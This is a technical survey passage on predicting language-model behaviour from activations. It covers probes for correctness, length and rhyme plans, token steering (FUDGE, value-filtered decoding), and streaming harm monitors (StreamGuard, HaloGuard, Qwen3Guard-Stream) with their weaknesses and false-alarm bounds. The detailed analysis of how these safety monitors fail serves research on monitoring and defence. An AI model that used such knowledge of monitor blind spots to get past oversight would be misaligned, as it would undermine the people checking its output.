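Dong and colleagues also applied two of the probes partway through the response. Accuracy was high at the start, fell in the middle and rose again toward the end. They interpret this as a sign that the model plans globally, then works token by token, then plans again. The best possible forecast cannot get worse on average as the text grows, because the longer prefix still includes the prompt. A simpler explanation for the fall in accuracy is that they trained the probes on activations from the end of the prompt, and activations in the middle of a sentence may be arranged differently.

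In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained linear classifiers, or probes, on the activations of one middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B at the last token of the prompt. A probe makes a forecast on a new prompt only if its confidence reaches a threshold. They set this threshold using separate validation data, choosing the lowest value at which the probe's predictions were at least 90% accurate.

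| Behavior | Prompts with a forecast | Accuracy of the forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Declining to answer a question as unanswerable | 15% and 44% (two datasets) | Over 90% |
| Refusing a malicious request | 83% | Over 90% |
| Failing to produce the required JSON format | Over 8% on two datasets, none on a third | At least 84% |

The 84% is below the 90% target, so a threshold that works on validation data does not guarantee the same accuracy on new prompts. Forecasts of whether the model would give a low-confidence answer were possible for only about 4% of prompts. The probes were also slightly less accurate for prompts that led to longer outputs. On multiple-choice questions, they could often predict which option the model would choose, but were close to random at predicting whether that option would be wrong.

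### Whether the answer will be correct

Ashok and May suggest that a probe can't predict errors because that would take knowledge the model lacks. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues had more success with open-ended questions, which they chose partly because a model can't easily get them right by guessing. For each of six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they trained the probe only on trivia questions, then tested it on five other kinds of question.

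They compared it with two alternatives. The first was a classifier trained on the same trivia labels, but it used a separate OpenAI model's numerical summary of the question's text instead of the activations. The second was the confidence the model stated when asked. The table gives the range of AUCs across the six models.

| Test questions | Probe | Classifier on question text | Stated confidence |
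|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.73–0.83 | 0.76–0.85 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.68–0.83 | 0.58–0.72 | 0.50–0.64 |
| Countries of cities | 0.73–0.88 | 0.66–0.71 | 0.50–0.76 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.78–0.86 | 0.34–0.53 | 0.50–0.91 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.59–0.77 | 0.57–0.64 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Math word problems (GSM8K) | 0.50–0.60 | 0.56–0.60 | 0.50–0.60 |

The text classifier beat the probe on trivia for five of the six models, but the probe was clearly better on most of the other factual questions. The text classifier seems to have learned which trivia topics are hard, which doesn't help with questions about birth years, while the probe found a signal that also works on other kinds of questions. Questions that some models answered with "I don't know" had even lower probe scores than the ones they got wrong, so the probe's direction may represent something like confidence.

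The trivia probe failed on the math word problems. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual and arithmetic correctness may have separate directions in the activations. But the probe did well on simple arithmetic such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so the difficulty seems to be with problems that take several steps. The models solved only 11% to 44% of the word problems, which suggests that they answered without writing out the steps. Probes trained on the word problems themselves did reasonably well on new ones, so the activations do contain some information about success on these problems, but not along the direction that works for trivia.

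*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (David, 2025) tests whether activations from early in a model's reasoning predict if its final answer will be correct. Qwen3-8B attempted 1,500 competition math problems, half from the two easiest levels and half from the two hardest, with up to 512 tokens for each. A linear probe on the activations after only four tokens of reasoning predicted correctness with an AUC of 0.84 and an accuracy of 76%. David concludes that the model computes an estimate of its chance of success within a few tokens.

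### How many tokens remain

Remaining length is a convenient outcome to study because every finished text gives an exact label for every position. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained two linear probes for each of three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One predicts the total length of the answer from the last token of the prompt. The other uses the activations at each position in the answer to predict how many tokens remain. They used seven datasets, two of which ask the model to count up or down.

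The natural baseline is the dataset's median length, which is the best single guess. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, the median missed the total length by 59 tokens on average, and the first probe missed it by 42. For predictions of the remaining length made during the answer, the median was off by 70 tokens and the second probe by 37. Across the five datasets that do not involve counting, the first probe's error was 57% to 88% of the median's.

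The estimate can also rise during the answer. In solutions by another model, Qwen3-4B, the estimate rose by an average of 73 tokens at the word "Wait" and fell by about one at comparable positions. An exact forecast would also jump at a token that signals more work. But all 55 cases came from solutions where the probe was already predicting poorly. In one, the estimate jumped from 71 to 277 when about 800 tokens remained. Merzouk and colleagues also point out that the probe may have learned that "Wait" tends to come well before the end, which would produce the same jump even if the model had not updated its own estimate.

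The probes often failed on new kinds of text. Merzouk and colleagues counted a transfer as successful if the probe did better than always guessing the new dataset's median. Probes trained on ordinary questions succeeded in 29 of 44 cases. Probes trained on counting succeeded in only 2 of 28, and both were transfers from counting up to counting down. A probe trained on counting can rely on the number in the prompt, which predicts the length perfectly in counting tasks but doesn't help with other text.

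The results also cover only answers that ended within 1,024 tokens. For the dataset with the longest reasoning, this excluded about a third of Llama's answers. An operator therefore can't use the probe to predict whether an answer will exceed its length limit, which is one of the main uses for such a forecast.

A model may have such an estimate in its activations and still fail to write to a requested length. *LARFT* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) attributes such failures to the lack of an internal representation of length. The results by Merzouk and colleagues suggest that models do have some representation of length, but it tracks how long the answer will probably be, not how close the text is to a target such as 500 words.

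### What else a probe could be detecting

A probe applied at the end of the prompt can use only information from the prompt. The main objection to these results is that the probe may detect something crude, such as the type of question or its general difficulty. A probe applied later in the text could also rely on how much the model has already written.

In David's experiment, the difficulty of the problems could explain much of the probe's performance. Qwen3-8B solved 85.1% of the easy problems and 32.1% of the hard ones. Predicting success for every easy problem and failure for every hard one would therefore be right 76.5% of the time, about as often as the probe, though with an AUC of 0.77 compared with the probe's 0.84. Within each group, the probe's AUC after four tokens was 0.77 for easy problems and 0.72 for hard ones, so it detects more than which group a problem came from. Some of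 what it detects could still be difficulty, because each group mixes two levels of difficulty.

David also compared the probe with next-token entropy and the length of the text so far, which together reached an AUC of at most 0.59. This comparison does not answer the objection, because neither is a good indicator of how hard the problem is.

The probe may also be forecasting length as much as correctness, because solutions were limited to 512 tokens. Of the 1,500 solutions, about 620 were wrong and 566 were unfinished at the limit. If David counted unfinished solutions as wrong, most of the failures could be solutions that were cut off.

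Merzouk and colleagues tested the objection more directly. They predicted the total length of Llama's answers on GSM8K from simple features of the prompt, using the same training questions as for the probe.

| Predictor of total length | Average error in tokens |
|---|---|
| Median | 58.7 |
| Length of the prompt | 52.4 |
| Words in the prompt | 52.0 |
| Both | 50.5 |
| Probe on activations | 42.3 |

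Simple features account for half of the probe's improvement over the median, so the other half must come from something less obvious in the prompt. Merzouk and colleagues also sampled ten new answers to each question. Each answer's length differed from the median of the other nine by 34.8 tokens on average, and from the median of all ten by 30.0. No forecast from the prompt alone can remove this variation, so the probe's error of 42.3 tokens is closer to the best possible result than it looks.

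To test whether the second probe merely tracks its position in the text, they compared it with a countdown that starts from the first probe's estimate at the end of the prompt and subtracts one for every token written. The second probe's average error was lower by more than one token in 13 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset, roughly equal in two and higher in five. For Llama on GSM8K, the average error was 37 tokens for the probe and 44 for the countdown. So in most cases, the activations during the answer contain information that the first estimate lacked.

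Another control tested whether the method was flexible enough to fit almost anything, by training the same kind of probe on shuffled labels. That probe's error was about 67 tokens, close to the 70 from always guessing the median. A probe trained on the true labels in the same run had an error of 35 tokens.

A stricter test would sample many answers to one question and check whether the probe ranks them correctly partway through. The activations at the last token of the prompt are the same for every answer, so the probe could only tell the answers apart by using the text written after the prompt, rather than the question's difficulty or topic.

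### Forecasts and plans

A probe can find anything in a model's activations that correlates with the outcome, whether or not the model uses it to generate the text. Similarly, a car's fuel gauge and the fuel in its tank both predict when the car will stop, but only changing the amount of fuel affects how far it goes. Calling a decoded quantity a plan implies that the model uses it to generate the text, and only an intervention can provide evidence of that.

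Merzouk and colleagues added their length direction to Llama's activations at every position. At one layer, this changed the average answer length from 227 tokens to between 155 and 283, depending on the strength and sign of the change. At two other layers, the effects were erratic, and in one case a change that should have lengthened the answers shortened them.

This is weak evidence that the model uses the estimate. Merzouk and colleagues chose the layer and the range of strengths after seeing the results, and they did not check whether a random direction has a similar effect. More importantly, pushing activations along a direction can change the output even if the model doesn't normally use that direction. They suggest instead removing the natural variation along that direction to see whether answer lengths change.

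### Rhyming couplets

Rhyming couplets are a good test case for planning, because the second line has to end in a word that rhymes with the end of the first. If the first line ends in "fright", the second might end in "night". A model could choose "night" at the start of the second line and write the line to lead up to it, or it could look back at "fright" only when it reaches the end of the line.

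In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) trained probes on the activations at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. In the largest models of three families, these probes predicted the rhyming word much better than probes on the activations at the first word of the second line. The signal tended to be stronger in larger models. In ordinary text, probes for the word eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing common words, though the rhyme was also about eight tokens away on average.

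They then used *activation patching* to test whether the models use this information. They ran a model on two versions of a first line, one ending in "fright" and one in "fear". They copied the activations at one position from the "fear" version into the "fright" version and let the model write the second line. After a successful patch at the last word, for example, the model wrote "and hoped that someone would appear". The next table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other word when they patched all layers at once.

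| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made much use of the information at the line break. In the other models, a probe could decode the rhyme there, but replacing that information changed almost nothing. Those models use the last word of the first line instead. Copying in blank activations, or activations from an unrelated sentence, almost never produced the other rhyme, so general disruption does not explain the effect.

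In Gemma-3-27B, Ma and Rui traced the effect to five attention heads, the components that carry information between positions. Together these heads accounted for about 90% of the effect that a patch at the line break can have. Each figure in the table comes from 100 second lines but only five pairs of first lines, so the exact percentages are uncertain, though the difference between 67% and 2% is too large for this uncertainty to matter.

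Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion four months earlier. They tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". They steered the models by taking the difference between the average activations for first lines with two different rhymes and adding it at a single token. For example, Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered toward rhymes with "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

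The two sets of results are consistent where they overlap. Maar and colleagues could steer every model at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The researchers disagree about what counts as a plan. Changing the activations at "wing" may work like replacing the word itself, so that when the model later attends to that position, it finds a different word to rhyme with.

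Maar and colleagues also require a plan to affect the words that come before the rhyme. To test this separately, they took the second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the last word, and had the model fill in the last word again. With no sign that the line belonged to a couplet, every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words had made that rhyme more likely. In steered lines, the earlier words also made the new rhyme more likely.

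They found a similar effect in answers to questions. When they steered a model toward an answer that starts with a consonant, it wrote "an" less often and "a" more often. This is a modest kind of planning, since predicting "a" or "an" well requires some estimate of the noun that follows.

So a coming word can influence the words before it, even in small models. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that attend to the end of the first line throughout the second. Changing only these heads reproduced between 59% and 93% of the steering effect in four couplets. At least in that model, much of the influence seems to come from attending back to the first line while writing the second, rather than from a choice stored at the start of the second line.

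### How far ahead the information reaches

Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, measured how predictability changes with how far ahead the predicted text is. They asked two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, to guess the heights of random British adults, one number after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 numbers by greedy decoding, with a different starting number for each sequence. Yan and colleagues then used the activations at each point to predict the later numbers.

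At a typical point in a sequence, the activations contained much more information about the next few numbers than about those further on. For a number eight tokens ahead, or two to three numbers later, the fit was much weaker near the start of the sequence than later on, when the activations accounted for nearly 80% of the variance for Llama and almost all of it for Qwen.

Their explanation is that a prompt written by a person is somewhat unfamiliar to the model, so its early plans are uncertain and liable to change. As the model's own text accumulates, the context becomes more familiar and the plan settles. A second experiment fits this account. When Llama had to continue a list of random numbers with an average of 50, its first new number averaged 43.7. When the list was made up of numbers Llama had generated this way, its first new number averaged 49.2. For Qwen, the difference was too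 small to distinguish from chance.

The increase in predictability has other possible explanations. Greedy decoding tends to fall into loops, and once a sequence of heights starts to repeat, the later numbers are easy to predict from the earlier ones even if the model has no plan. Each regression in that part of the analysis also used several thousand activations to fit only 69 sequences. Yan and colleagues appear to report how well the regressions fit those same sequences, which overstates how well they would predict new ones.

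The mathematics would guarantee an increase if the target were a fixed outcome, such as the final answer. Here the target was always eight tokens away, so the increase must come from the sequences becoming more regular or the activations becoming more informative. Sampling at a normal temperature would help separate these explanations, because it would break up many of the loops.

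## Acting on a forecast while the text is being written

Someone who can forecast how a text will end can steer the model toward an ending they want or stop the text early if it is likely to end badly.

### Weighting each token by its prospects

Suppose we want only happy endings from the story about the hotel and the spaceship. We could generate whole stories and discard the sad ones, which takes about 1.5 attempts per happy story. An ending with probability 0.01 would take a hundred attempts.

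Bayes' rule offers a way to do it in one attempt. It gives each next token $a$ the probability it has among texts that end as wanted:

$$P(a\mid x_{\le t},\,f=1)=\frac{p(a\mid x_{\le t})\;q(x_{\le t}\,a)}{q(x_{\le t})}$$

The numerator is the chance that the model writes $a$ next and the text then ends as wanted. The denominator is the sum of the numerators over all tokens, by the recursion for $q$. The software therefore only has to multiply each token's probability by the eventual probability after that token, then rescale.

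For "hotel" the product is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and for "spaceship" it is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. Dividing each product by their sum, 0.65, gives probabilities of 0.86 and 0.14. At the last draw a sad ending has $q=0$, so every story ends happily. Some stories still involve a spaceship, in the same proportion as among the unsteered model's happy stories.

If we multiply the steered probabilities along any whole text, each $q$ in a numerator cancels with the same $q$ in the next denominator. This leaves the text's original probability divided by $q_0$ if the text has the attribute, and zero if it does not. Steering with an exact forecast therefore gives the same distribution as discarding texts that lack the attribute.

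Steering depends only on the ratios between forecasts. A forecaster that gave 0.4 and 0.15 instead of 0.8 and 0.3 would produce the same story probabilities, because rescaling removes the common factor. This is why TRACE could steer well with scores that were not literal probabilities. A rule that stops a text at a fixed threshold depends on the forecasts' actual values, so halving them could change which texts it stops.

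### FUDGE

Estimating $q$ by resampling for every candidate token would be far too slow. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) trains a classifier to estimate it instead. Each training text is labeled for the attribute and cut at every position, and each prefix gets the label of the finished text. The classifier learns how often texts that begin in a certain way end up with the attribute, even if the prefix doesn't have it yet. During generation, it scores the 200 most probable next tokens. The method needs the model's token probabilities but not its activations.

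In one test, Yang and Klein had GPT-2 Medium complete the closing couplets of Shakespeare's 154 sonnets. The new line had to be in iambic pentameter, rhyme with the line before and end a sentence. They trained a classifier on 10 million texts by the same model to forecast whether each requirement would be met, then multiplied the three forecasts, which treats the requirements as independent.

The unsteered model never succeeded, a fine-tuned version succeeded 21% of the time, and FUDGE succeeded 44% of the time. Shakespeare's own lines scored 45%, because the automatic checker rejects archaic pronunciations and loose rhymes. With FUDGE, the grammar score fell from 0.52 to 0.44. In one couplet, the new line had to rhyme with "fear". After seven syllables, the model wrote "pretty clear" instead of "clear", so the rhyme fell on the tenth syllable, as required.

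FUDGE also kept text on topic more often than PPLM, an earlier method that uses a classifier to adjust the model's activations. Human raters judged 74% of FUDGE's texts to be on topic, compared with 45% of PPLM's. FUDGE had less effect on the formality of translations, raising a fine-tuned translation model's average formality score from 0.41 to 0.48. The formality classifier was trained on a separate collection of sentences, not on the translation model's own output, so its forecasts were not estimates of that model's $q$.

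### Steering since FUDGE

In *A Comparative Study of Controlled Text Generation Systems Using Level-Playing-Field Evaluation Principles*, Lorandi and Belz (2026) later reran 12 systems on common data and scored each with several classifiers. Most did worse than their developers had reported. They did not test FUDGE, but they did test several other systems that adjust token choices. When asked for positive or negative text, GeDi succeeded 91% of the time, PPLM 74%, and DExperts 50%, which is no better than chance. Simply asking Llama 2 70B for the sentiment also worked 91% of the time, though that model is far larger than the GPT-2 models that the other systems steered. On topics, GeDi succeeded 84% of the time and Llama 56%.

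FUDGE follows a single text and cannot take back a bad token. *Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) instead keeps many partial texts, weights each by an estimate of how well it will turn out, and occasionally replaces low-weight texts with copies of high-weight ones. Short Python programs compute the estimates, so the method needs no labeled examples for each grammar skill.

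Another weakness of weighting is that it changes the probabilities of all tokens, even in texts that would have turned out well anyway. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses a filter to avoid this. A probe on the model's activations estimates the chance that the finished response will be safe. If a sampled token would bring this chance below a threshold, the software draws another. The tokens that pass the filter keep their relative probabilities.

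| Test prompts | Harmless responses, no steering | Weighted tokens | Filtered tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 84% | 90.5% | 93.5% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 76% | 79.5% | 93.5% |
| BeaverTails | 86% | 88.5% | 92.5% |

The comparison favors the filter because it used $\lambda=0.2$ for the weighting method, the mildest of the five settings that Einbinder and colleagues tried. The weighting method multiplies each token's probability by $e^{\lambda V}$, where $V$ is the estimated chance of safety. At $\lambda=0.2$, a token certain to lead to a safe response gains only 22% relative to one certain to lead to harm. The filter's thresholds allowed it to intervene in 45% to 85% of the responses that would have been safe anyway. The same Llama model also labeled the probe's training data and judged the results. However, the filter was fairly robust to errors in the forecast. Adding random noise with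 twice the forecast's standard deviation lowered the filter's scores by at most six points.

### Detecting harm and forecasting it

Chatbots usually display text as they generate it. A moderation system that needs the complete response must either delay the display or let harmful text appear before it reacts. Applying such a system to partial text can cause many more false alarms. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter classifier on complete responses. It flagged 7% of benign responses when given them whole, but 37% when it rescored them after each token.

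Monitors of partial text can detect harmful content that the model has already written or forecast harmful content to come. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must". A detector should not flag this prefix, because it contains no usable instructions yet, but a forecaster should give it a high score if likely continuations are harmful.

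A forecaster can stop a text before any harm appears, but it will also stop some texts that would have turned out fine, even if its probabilities are exact. A perfect detector never stops a harmless text, but it can act only once the harm has begun. The training labels largely determine whether a monitor learns to forecast harm or to detect it.

| Monitor | Label during training | Harmful responses caught | Timing | False alarms |
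|---|---|---|---|---|
| Streaming Content Monitor, 7B (June 2025) | Harmful for nouns, verbs and other content words in harmful sentences | 97% | After 18% of the response on average | 2% |
| StreamGuard, 8B (April 2026) | Average harm score of 16 continuations | 95% | 93% by the end of the first harmful sentence | 4.5% |
| HaloGuard 2.0, 0.8B (November 2026) | Safe before the harm begins, harmful from there on | 80.5% | 48% of harm that starts midway caught, in an earlier version | 14% |

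These figures come from different test sets and don't rank the three systems.

Li and colleagues built the Streaming Content Monitor, which stops a response once it has flagged a set number of tokens. To create training labels, a language model marked the harmful sentences in about 13,000 harmful responses, and a program then labeled the content words in those sentences. Training also used the label of the whole response, to give the token scores some information about what might follow. Requiring more flagged tokens before stopping increased precision, the share of alarms that were correct, from about 84% to 98%, but lowered the share of harmful responses caught from about 99% to 91%. The monitor stopped about half of the harmful responses within the first 10% of their tokens, and over 80% within the first 30%.

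StreamGuard, by Kavumba and colleagues, is the clearest case of forecasting. For each training prefix, four models each generated four continuations, and a safety classifier scored them. The average score estimates $q$ for that mixture of models, which may differ from $q$ for the model that StreamGuard later monitors. The choice of models affected the results. StreamGuard caught 94% of harmful responses in time when trained on continuations from Llama 3 8B alone, compared with 86% for Qwen2.5 7B alone.

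Kavumba and colleagues object that the simpler FUDGE-style labels mark neutral openings such as "I" as unsafe whenever the response ends badly. This objection seems overstated because, as with outcome probes, a label from one ending is noisy but correct on average, provided that harmful and safe responses are as common in the training data as in the model's output. Using 16 continuations helps by reducing the noise.

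Using the highest of the 16 scores instead of the average increased the share of harmful responses caught in time from 92.6% to 95.1%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%. Unlike the average, the highest score does not estimate $q$. If a prefix leads to harm 5% of the time, at least one of 16 continuations will be harmful 56% of the time.

They mainly compared their method with Qwen3Guard-Stream, which learns to detect the point where a response becomes unsafe. The 8-billion-parameter version caught 90% of harmful responses in time, with about the same rate of false alarms. Qwen3Guard-Stream's training labels also come from sampled continuations. To make them, its developers look for the earliest prefix whose continuations are mostly unsafe and have a language model confirm it.

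### Monitors that judge only the prompt

A monitor can raise an early alarm based on the prompt alone. If most harmful prompts in a test set receive harmful responses, the monitor can score well without using the response.

Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026), in *HaloGuard 2.0*, found this problem in their own system. In their first training set, 98% of the 144,721 harmful responses were harmful from the first token. They tested the resulting monitor on 332 pairs, each with one safe and one harmful response to the same prompt. It flagged only the harmful response in 13.9% of pairs, both responses in 45.8% and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe one, as expected if it relied on the prompt. On the harmful responses, its first alarm typically came 40 tokens before the harm began.

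An alarm can be justified before the harm begins. If a model answers some prompt harmfully nine times out of ten, a high forecast at the first token is correct. It is a mistake to keep the forecast high once the response turns out to be a refusal.

The same thing seems to have happened to Li and colleagues' full-text classifier. In their data, 99% of harmful responses and 37% of benign ones came from harmful prompts. A rule that flagged every response to a harmful prompt would catch 99% of harmful responses and wrongly flag 37% of benign ones. On partial text, the 7-billion-parameter classifier caught 98% and wrongly flagged 37%. The Streaming Content Monitor wrongly flagged only 2%, so it must have used the responses. StreamGuard's timing is harder to interpret, because the first harmful sentence was the opening sentence in 91% of its test responses.

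Lenin and colleagues corrected their monitor with 106,043 new responses. They paired each safe response with a harmful one to the same prompt, and half of the harmful responses began with safe text. In an early attempt, the two responses in each pair came from different models. Accuracy on held-out pairs rose to 88%, but results on standard benchmarks barely changed, probably in part because the monitor had learned to distinguish the two models' styles.

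The released version averages the weights of the original and corrected monitors. Across six benchmarks, it catches 80.5% of harmful responses, up from 69.8%, and its false alarm rate is 14.3%, down from 23.0%. These gains may be somewhat inflated, because Lenin and colleagues modeled many of the new examples on errors the monitor had made on the same benchmarks. Averaging also made the monitor worse at detecting harm that starts midway through a response. In an earlier round, the averaged monitor caught 48% of such cases, while the corrected one alone caught 73%. Users see any harmful tokens that appear before the alarm, so Lenin and colleagues suggest holding back a short stretch of text before displaying it.

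### Forecasting safety from partial reasoning

A monitor has more time to act when a model reasons before it answers. In *Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?*, Chan, Yong and Bach (2025) tested whether a model's reasoning can be used to predict the safety of its final response to a harmful request. They gave harmful requests to open reasoning models, cut off each chain of thought after each successive sentence, and had the model respond from that point. An automatic judge then labeled the responses.

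One study compared a linear probe with several kinds of readers at predicting whether a model's response would be safe. The probe used the activations at the end of each sentence. Performance was measured by *F1*, which here combines precision with the share of safe responses found. Safe responses were usually the minority. For the 7-billion-parameter model s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 was between 0.69 and 0.74 on three sets of requests. GPT-4.1-nano, which read the text of the reasoning, scored between 0.51 and 0.55. Graduate students who read 60 examples averaged 0.57, or 0.52 if they had first received 100 labeled examples. Some said they had relied on cues such as the length of the reasoning or the word "illegal". The text was often misleading, since a model could write that a request was illegal and then fulfill it.

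The probe's advantage was less consistent on a measure of ranking across all thresholds than on F1. On the ranking measure, a text classifier scored about the same as the probe for one DeepSeek model and higher for another (0.61 to 0.54).

With s1.1-7B, the probe's F1 rose steadily from about 0.50 before any reasoning to between 0.75 and 0.80 at the end. The prompt alone therefore supplied a good part of the forecast. Chan and colleagues conclude that a reliable forecast requires about half of the reasoning.

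Chan and colleagues also found that probes trained to predict the stop-now answer, the response given if the reasoning stops at that point, could forecast the response after many more sentences of reasoning. These probes did better than ones trained specifically for that distance. Chan and colleagues infer that the model's stance is largely settled early. Another possible reason is that the stop-now probes had far more training examples, because they could use every cut in every chain.

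### How often an exact forecast can raise an alarm

As an earlier example showed, an exact forecast of harm that starts at 1% can reach 50% in at most 2% of texts, and at least half of those would have ended harmfully. The same argument works for any starting value $q_0$ and threshold $c$. If a monitor stops a share $A$ of texts when $q$, the probability of a harmful ending, reaches $c$, those texts contribute at least $cA$ to the average forecast, which stays at $q_0$, so

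$$q_0\ge cA,\qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad A\le\frac{q_0}{c}$$

This is a case of Ville's inequality. The share of stopped texts that would have ended harmfully is at least $c$.

| Threshold, starting from 1% | Texts stopped | Stopped texts that would have ended harmfully | Safe texts stopped, as a share of all texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | At most 10% | At least 10% | At most 9% |
| 50% | At most 2% | At least 50% | At most 1% |
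| 90% | At most 1.1% | At least 90% | At most 0.1% |

An exact forecast also never misses a harmful text, because $q$ must reach 1 by the end of the text. But $q$ might reach 1 only at the token that completes the harm, so the bound doesn't guarantee an early warning.

Einbinder and colleagues derive the same kind of limit for their filter. For a single prompt, if $p$ is the chance that the response will be safe and the filter acts when this chance falls below $c$, the share of safe responses it disturbs is at most

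$$\frac{c}{1-c}\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}$$

With $c=0.5$ and $p=0.99$, this is about 1%. With $p=0.5$, it is 100%, so the limit doesn't help with prompts that are risky from the start.

### Errors accumulate over many checks

The guarantee depends on the forecast being exact. Suppose a text is harmless throughout, but at each token an imperfect forecaster has a 0.1% chance of mistakenly putting the probability of harm above 50%. A single check would cause a false alarm in one of every thousand texts. Checking at each of 1,000 tokens would cause at least one false alarm in 63% of texts if the errors are independent. In practice, errors at neighboring tokens tend to be similar, so the increase is usually smaller, but every additional check still adds another chance of a false alarm.

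Good calibration at each check isn't enough to prevent this. Imagine a forecaster that uses only the latest sentence, in a population where 1% of texts end harmfully. At each check, it gives 0.4% of texts a forecast of 50%, and half of those do end harmfully. It gives the others about 0.8%, which is also correct. Each check therefore flags 20% of the harmful texts and 0.2% of the harmless ones. If the flags are independent across checks, after 100 checks it will have stopped nearly all the harmful texts and 18% of the harmless ones. It will have stopped 19% of all texts instead of at most 2%, and only about 5% of those stopped would have ended harmfully. The forecasts are correct on average at every check, but they are not a martingale, because the forecaster discards earlier evidence.

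The monitors described above reduce such errors by requiring more evidence. StreamGuard needs two alarming scores in a row, and HaloGuard needs either two in a row or one very high score. The Streaming Content Monitor counts flagged tokens over the whole response, so a long harmless response is more likely to reach the limit than a short one.

Einbinder and colleagues instead use held-out responses that turned out to be safe, and set the threshold so that the filter would have intervened at least once in no more than a chosen share of them. Because this counts whole responses rather than tokens, it accounts for the repeated checks. In their tests, the rate of unnecessary interventions stayed close to the chosen level. The guarantee holds only if new prompts resemble the held-out ones.

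False alarms matter most when harm is rare. If 1% of responses were harmful and the error rates in the table of monitors still held, about 18% of StreamGuard's alarms and 5% of HaloGuard's would be correct. Both shares would probably be higher in ordinary use, because the benchmarks include safe responses chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

### Stopped texts have no outcome

Once a monitor stops a text, nobody can observe how that text would have ended. If it stops 200 of 10,000 texts, the operator has outcomes for the other 9,800 but can't tell which of the 200 alarms were false. Banks likewise never learn whether the loan applicants they rejected would have repaid.

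Stopping texts with high forecasts of harm makes it hard to improve the forecaster using data from its own operation. Few or none of the finished texts had high forecasts, so they can reveal harm that the monitor missed but not its false alarms. Labeling every stopped text as harmful would be worse, because a forecaster trained on those labels would learn to repeat its false alarms. Steering causes a similar problem, since the outcome of a steered text doesn't show how the text would have ended without steering.

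Unlike a lender, the operator of a language model can often recover the missing outcomes by saving the prefix where the monitor stopped the text and letting the model continue from it without showing anyone the result. With one hidden continuation for each of the 200 stopped texts, the operator could estimate the share of correct alarms with a standard error of at most 3.5 percentage points. With many continuations from a single prefix, the operator could estimate $q$ for that prefix. This works less well for conversations and AI agents, because their endings also depend on what a user or another program would have done next.

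## What sampling randomness does to evaluations

Monitoring and steering concern the text a model is writing now. An evaluator judges the model by finished texts, but the model could have written different ones.

### What one output shows

If a model solves a problem once, its chance of solving it, $q$, must be above zero, but little else follows. A model with $q=0.05$ would succeed one time in twenty, so at the usual 95% standard a single success is consistent with any $q$ from 0.05 to 1. A single failure is consistent with any $q$ from 0 to 0.95. One output is enough only when luck couldn't explain the result. For example, Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that nobody would object to a sample of one if a model solved an important open problem.

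Most benchmarks take one output per question and report the average score. Suppose two models score 60%. The first always solves the same 60% of the questions and always fails the rest, while the second has a 60% chance of solving each question. If each model gets several tries per question and one correct try is enough, the second model's score rises and the first's stays at 60%.

| | Always solves the same 60% | Solves each question 60% of the time |
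|---|---|---|
| One try | 60% | 60% |
| At least one success in 3 tries | 60% | 93.6% |
| 3 successes in 3 tries | 60% | 21.6% |
| At least one success in 10 tries | 60% | 99.99% |
| 10 successes in 10 tries | 60% | 0.6% |

*Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of $k$ tries succeeds, and *all-k-correct* is the probability that all of them do. Both are averages over the questions:

$$\text{pass@}k=\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-q)^k\right],\qquad \text{all-}k\text{-correct}=\mathbb{E}\left[q^k\right]$$

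Pass@k is useful when something can pick out the successful try, such as a test suite for a program or a checker for a proof. All-k-correct is more informative for someone who has to act on every answer without checking it.

To estimate either metric, an evaluator runs the model $n$ times on a question, with $n$ at least $k$, and counts the $c$ correct answers. The unbiased estimates come from looking at every possible group of $k$ tries among the $n$:

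$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\binom{c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

Raising $c/n$ to the power $k$ instead overestimates the model's reliability on average. With $q=0.6$ and five tries, the average of $(c/5)^3$ is 0.30, but the true chance of three successes in a row is 0.216.

Extra tries also help unevenly. *Jais 3* (2026), a technical report on a family of Arabic-centered models, samples eight answers to each problem from the AIME mathematics competition and gives pass@k for $k$ of 1, 2, 4 and 8. Eight answers contain 28 pairs but only one group of eight, so at $k=8$ each problem scores either 1 or 0.

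### Variation between questions and between runs

Someone who runs $N$ questions $K$ times each and averages all the results gets a score whose variance has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{score})=\frac{1}{N}\left(\mathrm{Var}(q)+\frac{\mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]}{K}\right)$$

A benchmark score varies partly because another set of questions might have been easier or harder, and partly because the model might have answered the same questions differently. Separating these two sources of variance is standard in statistics. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the method to language model benchmarks, treating the questions as a random draw from a much larger population.

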